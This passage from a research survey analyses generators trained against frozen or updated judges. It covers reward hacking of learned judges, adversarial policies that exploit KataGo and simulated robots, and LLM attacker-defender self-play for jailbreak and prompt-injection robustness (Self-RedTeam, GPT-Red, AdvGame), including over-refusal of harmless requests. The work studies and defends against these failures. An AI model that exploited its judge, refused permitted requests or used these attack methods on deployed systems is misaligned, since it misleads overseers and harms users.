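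Labels from an exploited reward cause a similar problem. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) points out that a reward model that keeps learning from such a reward, with no filter on its data, would learn to reward the exploit. The judge's updates have to come from a source that the generator isn't also exploiting.

*A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* (Sarr, 2026) simulates the drift in a setting small enough to measure exactly. The generator writes sequences of four tokens from a vocabulary of eight, which gives 4,096 possible outputs. Each output has a fixed true quality that the judge can't see. The judge starts out partly accurate and then trains on the generator's outputs. Sarr measured how closely the judge's ranking of all the outputs matched their ranking by true quality, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

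| Judge | Mean true quality | Judge's agreement with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| Updated after every generator update | 1.59 | 0.45 |
| Updated after every tenth | 1.91 | 0.67 |
| Updated after every tenth, plus a few true labels | 1.98 | 0.72 |
| Continually corrected with true labels | 2.21 | 0.99 |

When the judge updated every time, its agreement with true quality fell sharply, yet the scores it gave the generator kept rising. True quality improved in the first round and then barely changed, because the generator soon wrote almost the same sequence every time. It ended up no better than with a frozen judge.

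The simulation illustrates drift fairly well but is weak evidence for ranking the remedies. Each condition had only five seeds, and one seed in the constant-update condition did much worse than the others. An ensemble of judges raised the mean to 1.75, which Sarr attributes to avoiding that one bad outcome. Part of the advantage of slower updates may have the same cause. Oddly, the slowly updated judge also trained a better generator than the frozen judge did, even though it agreed slightly less with true quality. The simulation has no language model and very few possible outputs, so it can't be used to determine how often a real judge should be updated.

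*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also supports the need for outside labels. It cites work on language models in which purely self-generated rewards often failed to produce a reliable judge, and concludes that training still requires human preference data. The paper warns that a generator and judge can adapt to each other until they settle on a less visible form of reward hacking. A hidden check is therefore as necessary for an updated judge as for a frozen one. Without outside labels, keeping the judge frozen and having an opponent criticise the generator's outputs to it may be better than updating the judge.

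The table compares the main experiments.

| Task | Source of fresh labels or data | Judge updates | Result | Remaining failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating GPT-5-Chat | Teacher's responses | One per generator update, after warm-up | No runaway length in about 1,600 steps | Responses 13–33% longer than the teacher's |
| Maths | Reference answers and a precise rule | One per generator update | No collapse | Only about 0.5 points better than the rule alone |
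| Video | Real videos, ranked in pairs | Ten per generator update | More motion, no collapse by step 600 | Lower image quality, short test |
| Iterated human feedback | Gold model's preferences on new outputs | Once per round | Much less over-optimisation | Gains level off after three rounds |
| Musical accompaniment | Real songs | 67 in 1,000 steps, mostly early | Variety close to real songs | Invalid output without fixed rules |
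| Number puzzle | Demonstrations, 10% of them cheating | Only when accuracy is below 80% | Cheating falls from over 96% to 1% | Some instability, depends on the demonstrations |
| Toy simulation | None | One per generator update | No better than a frozen judge | Judge drifts from true quality |

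## Fixed opponents in games and image classification

Games and image recognition offer cleaner tests of training against a fixed target, because the game's rules or the image labels determine who is right. Most of these experiments date from before 2025 and used small networks. But in several, researchers repaired the target and then attacked it again, which is rare in work on language-model judges.

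In the games, a frozen player called the victim takes the place of the judge, and an adversary trains to beat the victim. The adversary's win rate corresponds to the judge's score, and its results against other opponents serve as the hidden check.

### A blocker that never stands up

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner must get past a blocker to reach a finish line. The runner had trained for at least 680 million time steps against randomly chosen earlier versions of its opponent. The researchers froze the runner and trained a new blocker for 20 million steps, rewarding it only for the result of the game. The frozen runner's behaviour is just part of the environment, so training the blocker is an ordinary single-player problem.

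The new blocker lay on the ground in contorted positions and never stood up, and the runner fell over without any contact. This blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal one. Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker's position from the runner. The blinded runner beat the new blocker in 99% of games, although it lost 78% of games to a normal blocker, up from 47%. The new blocker had therefore been winning because of what the runner saw. Strange behaviour alone wasn't enough, since a blocker that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of games.

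The attack was weaker in sumo, where a player that falls over loses. The adversary knelt in the centre of the ring and outperformed normal opponents against only one of three humanoid victims. It did even worse against four-legged robots, perhaps because their bodies give an adversary fewer joint positions to manipulate.

Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%, but the runner forgot how to play against a normal blocker. Mixing both opponents in training reduced the forgetting. In either case, a new adversary won at least as often as the first one had, this time by tripping the runner. Gleave and colleagues found this somewhat encouraging because the new adversary had to interfere physically. By contrast, *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) reports that victims retrained against its own adversaries became substantially more resilient to adversaries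 from other algorithms.

### A weak Go player that beats KataGo

The robots weren't especially good at their games, which might have explained their weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, ruled out that explanation for Go by attacking KataGo, the strongest public Go program at the time. Their adversary started from random weights and played against frozen copies of KataGo, first early versions and then later ones with more look-ahead search. It learned only from its own moves, but it could query KataGo's network to predict the replies.

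The first adversary got KataGo, playing without search, to pass early and end the game while behind on points. The adversary won 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing too soon, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

The researchers repeated the attack on the patched version and found a different exploit. The second adversary gets KataGo to build a large group of stones that forms a closed loop, then surrounds the group and captures it. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search, and 95.7% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is already stronger than the best human players. Even at ten million positions per move, the unpatched KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. KataGo's estimate of its own chance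 of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often dropped only one move before the capture.

The adversary was otherwise a weak player. A novice on the research team beat it, and it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level, after more than 2,300 games on a public server. Training it took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

The exploit also changed during training. After about 220 million steps, the adversary was beating KataGo without search by capturing large groups in cluttered positions, but it won almost no games against KataGo with 4,096 positions of search. It switched mainly to loops at around 270 million steps and did poorly against search until nearly 500 million. If training had stopped earlier, search would have looked like a sufficient defence.

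### What happened when the defenders retrained

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with these loops. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched only 32 positions. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved versions, and it won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions, still by capturing loops.

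Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was this one, after KataGo had trained on such positions for longer. For the second, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and retraining KataGo. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different network design, in case KataGo's design caused the weakness. The table shows how often newly trained adversaries won.

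| Defender | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, fresh adversary | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The first adversary in the table found a new exploit, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. All the others captured loops. To a human player, these loops are minor variations that are equally easy to defend against, but KataGo did not generalise well from one to the next.

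The nine rounds did help. Each retrained defender beat the previous adversary more than 95% of the time at 256 positions of search, and the fresh adversary's win rate fell to 4% when the final defender searched 4,096 positions. But that adversary had used less than 5% as much computation as the defender, and it still won most games at 512 positions. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, and that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust.

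### Cycling, fictitious play and leagues

In the Go results, the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. When wins form a cycle like this, as in rock-paper-scissors, training only against the latest opponent can fail.

Suppose the first player always plays rock. The best reply is paper, the best reply to paper is scissors, and the best reply to scissors is rock again. Each new player has a perfect win rate against its predecessor, but after three updates training is back where it began. Unlike the gradient rotation described earlier, this cycle doesn't depend on the size of the training steps.

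Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, instead plays the best reply to the average of all past opponents. In the table, ties between best replies go to the move that wasn't played last. The final column gives the average score of the best reply against the mixture of moves so far, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1.

| Round | Move | Rock, paper, scissors so far | Best reply to the average | Its average score |
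|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Paper | 1, 1, 0 | Paper | 1/2 |
| 3 | Paper | 1, 2, 0 | Scissors (tied with paper) | 1/3 |
| 4 | Scissors | 1, 2, 1 | Scissors | 1/4 |
| 5 | Scissors | 1, 2, 2 | Scissors | 1/5 |
| 6 | Scissors | 1, 2, 3 | Rock (tied with scissors) | 1/6 |
| 9 | Rock | 4, 2, 3 | Paper (tied with rock) | 1/9 |

With this rule for ties, the best reply gains exactly 1/n after n rounds, so the mixture approaches the unbeatable strategy of playing each move a third of the time. The latest player always makes a single predictable move, so an opponent can always beat it. A developer using this method therefore has to keep all the players or train one that imitates their average.

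The guarantee also requires a true best reply in every round. The robot runner had trained against many past opponents, but apparently none of them had lain down. When each new player starts from the previous one and improves by small steps, they can all miss the same strategy.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the strategy game StarCraft II, addressed this with a league of current players and frozen past ones. Its main agents trained against themselves and the league, with extra games against opponents that were hard for them to beat. Other players, called exploiters, were trained only to find weaknesses, some in the current main agents and others in the league as a whole. Copies of the exploiters then joined the league, so the main agents had to learn to beat them. Developers have since tried such populations with language-model defenders too. Wang and colleagues suggest that training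 with a population may be more robust than plain self-play but needs more computation.

### Language models that play games

*Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used a word game called Adversarial Taboo. An attacker knows a secret word and tries to get the defender to say it without realizing it, while the defender tries to guess it. A program finds the winner by checking whether the word appears, so the game needs no learned judge. Models with 7 and 13 billion parameters first imitated games played by GPT-4. In each of three rounds, a frozen copy of each model then played both roles, and the model trained on the recorded games. Scores on reasoning benchmarks rose with each round.

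In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) directly compared self-play with training against fixed opponents. They trained Qwen3-4B on noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. In self-play, a single, continually updated model played both roles. In the comparison runs, the opponent was a random player, Mistral-Small-3 or Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite.

| Step | Win rate against fixed Gemini | Self-play win rate against the version 16 steps earlier |
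|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

SPIRAL interprets the rising win rate against Gemini as exploitation, but these figures can't establish that. A model that was learning to play well would also beat Gemini more often, and a model that plays a recent copy of itself will win about half its games whether or not it is improving.

The benchmark results are better evidence. Training against the random player led to collapse. Training against the fixed models helped at first, but the gains levelled off, whereas self-play kept improving the model's reasoning. Self-play on all three games raised the average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5%. Exploitation is one possible reason the gains against fixed models levelled off. Another is that the model lost every game to Gemini at step 16, so the rewards initially gave it almost nothing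 to learn from. Testing the Gemini-trained model against new opponents would help distinguish between these explanations.

In self-play, a game that favours the first player might average +0.3 for that role and −0.3 for the other. *SPIRAL* corrects for this by subtracting a separate running average for each game and role, so a win by the first player counts as +0.7 and a win by the second as +1.3. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning within about 200 steps, and its accuracy on maths fell from 35% to 12%. This happened even though the rules of the game scored every result correctly, so a perfect judge doesn't guarantee stable self-play.

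### Classifiers that defeat one kind of attack

In image classification, the roles are reversed: the classifier trains and the method of attack stays fixed. An attacker makes small changes to an image so that the classifier mislabels it. In adversarial training, the classifier learns from these altered images, with their correct labels. The cheapest common attack, the fast gradient sign method, changes every pixel value by the maximum allowed amount ε in a single step:

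δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(x, y)),

where ℓ is the classifier's loss on image x with label y. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes several smaller steps and usually begins from a random point within the allowed range.

A classifier can learn to make the single-step attack fail. Suppose the loss is 0.2 on the original image, 2.0 at half the maximum change and 0.1 at the maximum. The single-step attack makes the maximum change and fails, while PGD can stop halfway and succeed. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes this as gradient masking, in which the classifier's gradient no longer points towards harmful changes.

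Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named the resulting sudden failure "catastrophic overfitting" in *Fast is better than free*. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and tested them with PGD.

| Attack used in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One full step from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| One full step from a random start | 85.3% | 44.0% |
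| The same with a step 1.25 times as large | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| The same with a step twice as large | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Seven small steps | 82.5% | 50.7% |

Neither of the two complete failures shows up in accuracy on unaltered images. A random start helps because the altered images then cover more of the allowed range, but doubling the step size pushes them all back to the edges of that range.

The training curve looks much like reward hacking. In a run described in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), accuracy under PGD dropped suddenly at around epoch 13, just as accuracy under the single-step attack jumped. Wong and colleagues caught such collapses by running PGD on a small batch of training images and stopping training when accuracy fell. This raised the first classifier in the table to 38.9% accuracy under PGD, although its accuracy on unaltered images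 was only 71.1%. Researchers have since found several other ways to prevent the collapse, but according to *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024), its mechanism is still poorly explained. *SORA* (2026) still uses plain single-step training as a baseline for judging whether newer methods avoid the collapse.

Freezing the source of the attacks can also help. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) alternated between attacks computed on the current classifier and attacks computed on other, already trained models. The classifier can't weaken the frozen models' attacks by changing its own gradient, as it can with attacks computed on itself. Training this way made the classifier much more robust to attacks transferred from models left out of training, but slightly less accurate on unaltered images. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), it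 still failed against a new attack that took a random step before the gradient step.

A model trained against a strong attack can still overfit to its training images. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained on a fixed set of images, using PGD to recompute the attacks throughout. On CIFAR-10, the error rate on test images altered with the same kind of attack reached a low of 43.2% soon after the first cut in the learning rate at epoch 100. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling. On ImageNet, a much larger set, the error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. Rice and colleagues found that stopping at the best checkpoint did as well as nearly all the more elaborate methods published by then, though choosing that checkpoint on the test set makes its score look slightly better than it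 is.

### What carries over to frozen judges

The result most relevant to a judge is that defenders hold up better against known attacks than against new ones. A repaired judge that rejects all the old exploits has passed only the test that KataGo passed when the first loop-capturing adversary stopped winning. This supports the earlier advice to test a repaired judge with a newly trained generator, preferably several from different starting points. In Go, training such an attacker took far less compute than training the defender. Robust overfitting is a separate reason to test on prompts the generator hasn't trained on, because a generator can also do well only on familiar prompts.

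The exact win rates and collapse times don't transfer to text generators trained against a frozen judge. Image attacks are allowed to change each pixel only slightly and usually follow the classifier's gradient, whereas a generator can write any text but normally learns only from the judge's scores. The Go adversary had more information than most generators, since it could query KataGo's network while choosing each move.

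The Go adversary also won under the rules, and its success was misleading only as a measure of general skill, whereas a generator that fools a language-model judge hasn't succeeded.

A weak player has almost no chance of beating KataGo by playing well, so exploitation was the only practical way to earn reward. This makes Go more like the hardest training problems, where Lyu and colleagues found exploitation, than the easy ones.

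## Attacker and defender under a fixed safety classifier

Attackers and defenders can also be language models. The attacker writes a prompt meant to make the defender misbehave, the defender answers, and a frozen judge decides who won, as the rules would in a game. Depending on the task, the judge is a safety classifier, a prompted language model, or a program that checks whether the defender broke a rule.

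The attacker gains when the judge mistakenly labels a harmless answer harmful. When the judge misses a harmful answer, the defender gains and the attacker gets no reward, so training does not push the attacker to find more answers like it.

### Making blanket refusal costly

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a single model as both attacker and defender. They call the method Self-RedTeam and first released it in June 2025. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it to mislead the defender while keeping its intent. The defender sees only the rewritten version. A frozen classifier, WildGuard-7B, then gives yes-or-no verdicts on whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal.

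The defender gains r₁ for a harmless response and loses r₁ for a harmful one. It gains r₂ for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses r₂ for doing the opposite. The attacker's reward from the game is the negative of the defender's. If r₁ and r₂ are both 1, the rewards are as follows.

| Request | Response | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
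| Harmful | Harmless answer | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | 0 | 0 |

Both players also gain or lose a fixed amount of reward depending on whether they separate their private reasoning from their answer in the required format. The attacker gains additional reward if its rewritten request stays in the same category as the original, harmful or harmless, and loses reward if it doesn't.

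The harmless requests stop the defender from winning by refusing everything. If a share h of the requests is harmful, a defender that always refuses earns r₁ + (2h − 1)r₂ on average, while a perfect defender earns r₁ + r₂. The two earn the same when every request is harmful, but when half are harmful and r₁ and r₂ are both 1, the defender that always refuses earns half as much. Liu and colleagues therefore used equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, 26,000 in total. The attacker rewrote half of each kind, and the defender received the rest unchanged.

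La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reflections and Fragments* that, in multi-turn conversations, refusing everything is an optimal strategy for the defender if the game includes only malicious users and refusing is always safe.

Including harmless requests doesn't guarantee a useful defender, though. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B without private reasoning, it answered only 52.8% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. A version trained with private reasoning and some ordinary instruction data answered 93.6%.

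### Training one player alone

When only the attacker trains, the frozen defender and the frozen classifier together act as a frozen judge of its prompts, so the earlier argument about collapse applies. Suppose attack A succeeds 60% of the time and attack B 50%. Against a frozen defender, A remains the better choice however often the attacker uses it. If the defender also trains and reduces A's success rate to 20%, the attacker does better by switching to B.

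The attacker that Liu and colleagues trained alone collapsed onto a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, even when it started from unrelated requests. When GPT-4o sorted its attacks into 35 known tactics, 86.3% fell under one. With self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%, and the attacks were 17.8% more diverse on a measure based on sentence embeddings. The attacker trained alone also kept the original request's category only about 60% of the time, so its high success rate came partly from changing the task.

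A collapsed attacker can still be effective against other models. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 attacker against a frozen GPT-4.1. In conversations of up to five turns, it succeeded on 91% of the objectives in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. It also succeeded on 82% to 88.5% against three smaller models it had not trained against. GPT-4.1 was probably harder to attack than these models, so the result doesn't show that the attacker would succeed against a stronger defender.

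When Liu and colleagues trained only the defender, it soon gave almost no harmful responses in training but coped less well with unfamiliar attacks. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-14B. WildJailbreak contains harmful requests disguised as acceptable ones and harmless requests that look harmful. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to GPT-4o's on ordinary requests.

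| Training | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | HarmBench attacks that succeed | Harmless lookalikes answered | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.2% | 13.1% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Defender alone | 51.4% | 8.3% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.6% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Defender alone, with instruction data | 50.5% | 8.4% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, with instruction data | 37.2% | 6.4% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

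Self-play made the model safer than training the defender alone did, but without instruction data it also made the model much worse at ordinary conversation. Adding that data fixed the problem but reduced the safety gain.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from an attacker that adapts. The lone defender appears to have trained only on plain requests, with no disguised ones. Self-play also produced about 50% more training examples. A fairer baseline would train the defender on requests rewritten by a fixed attacker, as a later experiment did.

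Across four models that already had safety training, self-play with instruction data reduced the success rate of disguised attacks by 33% to 68% relative to the starting rate. The headline reduction of "up to 95%" matches Llama's result on plain harmful requests, where the success rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%.

Attacks that adapt to the defender still worked after training, though less often. For the three Qwen models, the success rate of a method that repeatedly refines a single prompt fell from 22–31% to 11–19%. The success rate of a method that plans attacks over several turns fell from 76–88% to 62–80%.

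### What the equilibrium theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues support their method with a theorem about Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In the theorem, an unsafe response scores −1, a refusal scores 0, and other safe responses score between 0 and 1. The defender tries to raise the expected score and the attacker tries to lower it. According to the theorem, the defender responds safely to every possible prompt at equilibrium.

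Suppose the equilibrium defender gave an unsafe response to some prompt. The attacker could then send that prompt every time and hold the defender's score to −1, so the attacker's equilibrium strategy must do at least as well. But the defender could score 0 by refusing everything. It would therefore gain by changing strategy, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

This argument treats the defender as giving one fixed response to each prompt, whereas language models usually sample their responses. Let v be the expected score at equilibrium. The attacker can't gain by choosing a different prompt, so the defender's average score must be at least v on every prompt. If the defender responds unsafely with probability p and otherwise earns the top score of 1, its average is 1 − 2p. The condition then requires only that

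p ≤ (1 − v)/2.

When v is 0, the defender could respond unsafely half the time to a prompt that the attacker never uses. The original conclusion holds for sampled responses if every safe response scores 0, but then the defender gets no reward for being useful.

The guarantee also depends entirely on the judge. A response counts as safe if the judge gives it a score of at least 0, even if the judge has misclassified a harmful response. Liu and colleagues checked whether their gains were specific to WildGuard by training Qwen2.5-7B with another classifier, Qwen3Guard, and scoring it with WildGuard. The trained model still improved on the original.

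Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) provide a more independent test in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*. They scored the published Self-RedTeam version of the same model with GPT-4o. Attack success fell from 31.6% to 16.8% on HarmBench and from 69.6% to 41.1% on WildJailbreak. It stayed at 36.3% on DAN, a collection of prompts that real users wrote to get around safety training, although Liu and colleagues had reported a fall from 39.0% to 22.2%. Most of the improvement therefore holds under a different judge, but the gain on DAN does not.

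The theorem also does not show that training reaches an equilibrium. By the end of training, the defender's responses to its own attacker were almost all harmless, but the prompt-refining attack still succeeded at least 11% of the time according to another classifier. Unless the two classifiers disagreed on all those cases, the defender had not reached the equilibrium the theorem describes.

The training rewards also differ from those in the theorem. With r₁ = r₂, a harmful answer to a request classified as harmless scores 0, the same as a refusal. Liu and colleagues treat the format and category rewards as constraints on the players, so their guarantee covers only attackers that obey those constraints. The theorem is a reasonable motivation for training both players, but it isn't evidence that a particular trained model is safe.

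### GPT-Red and a varied set of defenders

OpenAI reported a much larger version of attacker-and-defender training in July 2026. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker with about as much compute as OpenAI had used for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. They focused on prompt injection, in which text from an untrusted source, such as a web page or email, makes a model act against its user's or developer's instructions.

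The attacker can edit one designated part of what the defender reads, and can test attacks on the defender before submitting a final version. It earns a reward if that version achieves a set goal. To earn full reward, the defender must resist the attack and complete its original task, so stopping whenever it sees something suspicious isn't enough.

An attack that breaks the rules of the exercise receives no reward. Programs and language models check that the attacker has changed only what a real adversary could change. In the environments for harmful requests, further checks reject prompts that already contain the forbidden material, because a reply that restates it would give the user nothing new. These checks are needed because attackers also exploit the judge. Wallace and colleagues note that their attackers often found ambiguous cases in which a harmless reply broke the literal wording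 of the grader's rule.

In a controlled run, the attacker's success rate repeatedly fell as the defender learned to resist its current strategy, then recovered as the attacker found another. The same pattern could appear if the two were only cycling through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. To check, Wallace and colleagues matched attackers from different points in training with earlier and later defenders. The later attackers did better against nearly all the defenders, which suggests that the attacker was making real progress.

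Wallace and colleagues report that training the attacker alone made it better against the defender it faced but worse against others, and made its strategies more likely to collapse, which agrees with the Self-RedTeam result. They give no figures for this, but they do show that defenders trained against a learning attacker improved faster and ended up more robust than those trained against a frozen one, even one that could refine its attacks by querying the defender.

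In preliminary experiments with a single defender, attackers often collapsed to a narrow class of attacks even when self-play updated the defender. Adding more defenders, especially ones that resisted different attacks, reduced this collapse.

Training against a group of defenders can keep an attacker's strategies varied, but not if the defenders all share a weakness. Suppose attack A succeeds 80% of the time against one defender and 10% against another, and attack B does the reverse. If the attacker faces both defenders equally often, always using A succeeds 45% of the time, while identifying the defender and choosing accordingly succeeds 80% of the time. But if a third attack succeeds 85% of the time against both defenders, the attacker can still end up using only that one.

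Such a group can include frozen players, as the leagues used in games can. Wallace and colleagues trained one attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried each successful attack on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, so the attacker had learned to adapt to its opponent even though none of the opponents was learning.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which improved in every robustness test that Wallace and colleagues report:

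- Fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded in scenarios from a 2025 public competition on prompt injection.
- None of the human-written attacks from that competition succeeded, once the researchers had discounted one grading error.
- On attacks, datasets and a whole domain kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks.
- In one hard category of direct attacks, it resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1.

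GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many other ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of GPT-Red. The competition scenarios were new to the attacker, which strengthens that test, but GPT-Red had not trained against GPT-5.6. As in Go, only an attacker newly trained against GPT-5.6 would show how far the low success rate holds.

### Separate players and pairwise verdicts

AdvGame, first released by Paulus and colleagues in December 2025, trains the attacker and defender as separate models. The attacker has to make the defender treat a harmful request as harmless, or a harmless request as harmful. Its reward is not the exact opposite of the defender's. If it were, the attacker could win by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither a useful answer nor a good way to decline.

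The judge compares two outputs and picks the better one, which Paulus and colleagues expected to be more reliable than scoring each output separately. An attack that changes the meaning of the original request can't win a comparison against one that preserves it. Both players learn from these preferences through DPO or a related method. The outputs come from models whose weights are a moving average over recent training steps, which smooths out sudden changes.

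The table shows how often attacks succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o as the judge. The three rows after the full method show variants that each change one part of it.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Full method with DPO | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker doesn't learn to attack better | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores each output separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
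| No averaging of weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
| GRPO version | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |

The fixed attacker still rewrote requests and learned the required format, but it had no reward for succeeding. The Self-RedTeam comparison lacked this fairer baseline. Letting the attacker learn halved the attack success rate on WildJailbreak but made almost no difference on HarmBench. Most of the improvement over the original model occurred even with a fixed attacker, and the type of judge and weight averaging mattered more than whether the attacker learned.

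Scoring outputs separately also produced misleading training curves. Both players appeared to earn higher validation rewards than with pairwise judging, even though the final defender was less safe and less useful. The rewards came from different judges, so a developer can't compare them to choose between the judges. Paulus and colleagues suspect that separate scores are easier to exploit, but they don't claim that this is always true.

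The GRPO version was unstable, and its defender's rewards declined during training. That version also used separate scores, so its results don't isolate the effect of GRPO. Compared with the GRPO version, the DPO version with separate scores did about equally well on HarmBench, worse on WildJailbreak and better on DAN, so the judge may explain much of the difference.

Bullwinkel and colleagues later found that GRPO could train both the attacker and the defender stably. They trained the attacker alone first, then alternated between the two every ten steps, and they standardised each part of the reward separately. Without the initial attacker training, the defender dominated because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering strong ones. Over three seeds, attack success on WildJailbreak averaged 21.8% with the initial training and 32.1% without it. The size of this benefit is uncertain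 because the runs without initial training had a standard deviation of 16.9 points.

GRPO still narrowed the attacker's strategies. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two methods that preserve randomness in token selection, but neither restored much variety of strategy. They suggest rewarding new strategies directly or training against several different defenders.

Different scoring explains most of the gap between the XSTest results for AdvGame and those for the defenders trained by Bullwinkel and colleagues. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their defenders answer 94–96% of the harmless requests in XSTest, compared with 81.2% for AdvGame, but they took the AdvGame figure from Paulus and colleagues. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B answered 82.4% in Paulus and colleagues' tests and 95.6% in Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests, so both methods left the model close to its starting point.

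AdvGame made one model, Llama-3.1-8B, much more likely to refuse harmless requests. The model answered only 69.9% of those in WildJailbreak, down from 98.8%. Reports of a low attack success rate should therefore always include a measure of unnecessary refusals.

### One set of weights or two

Self-RedTeam saves memory by training one set of weights as both attacker and defender. Liu and colleagues report that self-play used no more GPU memory than training the defender alone, but took 44–48% longer. They also found that results varied less between checkpoints with self-play than with defender-only training when both used instruction data. This supports training both roles, but it doesn't show that shared weights are more stable than separate ones. Because the roles shared weights, they had to standardise the advantages for each role separately for training to work well.

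Paulus and colleagues argue against using one model for both roles because the roles have opposing aims. Training the attacker could make the defender less safe, and safety training could make the attacker refuse to attack. They needed a version of Llama without safety training as the attacker because the ordinary version refused the role. They also point out that a shared model keeps its attacking skill after training, so a user might draw it out with the right prompt. With separate models, the developer can release the defender and keep the attacker private.

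The conflict between the roles can be measured from their gradients. Let g_A be the direction that improves the attacker and g_D the direction that improves the defender. A shared model moves along g_A + g_D, and for a small step the defender's objective improves in proportion to

|g_D|² + g_A · g_D.

If the two gradients have equal length and the cosine of the angle between them is c, the defender improves 1 + c times as much as it would with its own gradient alone, so it makes no progress when c = −1.

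In *Reflections and Fragments* (October 2026), La Malfa and colleagues report a cosine of about −0.005 between the attacker's and defender's gradients. If the gradients were equally long, this would reduce the defender's improvement per step by only 0.5%. If the attacker's gradient were ten times as long, the reduction would be 5%. Random directions would typically give a cosine of about 0.003 in size, and the measured value has a z-score of −1.04, so it isn't clearly different from zero. La Malfa and colleagues interpret the analysis as evidence that the gradients collide, but the cosine gives little support to that view. An average near zero could still hide stronger conflicts in particular layers or on particular prompts.

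An earlier paper, *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026), provides better evidence for separation. It introduced Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, which freezes a base model and trains a small add-on (a LoRA adapter) for each role. On Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, La Malfa and colleagues report better safety than with shared self-play and no loss of reasoning ability. Their attackers and defenders also did better against models from shared self-play. The method trains up to 100 times fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, which removes much of the efficiency advantage of sharing.

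This comparison both separates the roles and freezes the base model. Freezing alone could preserve abilities that full fine-tuning damages. Training a shared adapter on the same frozen base would distinguish the two effects.

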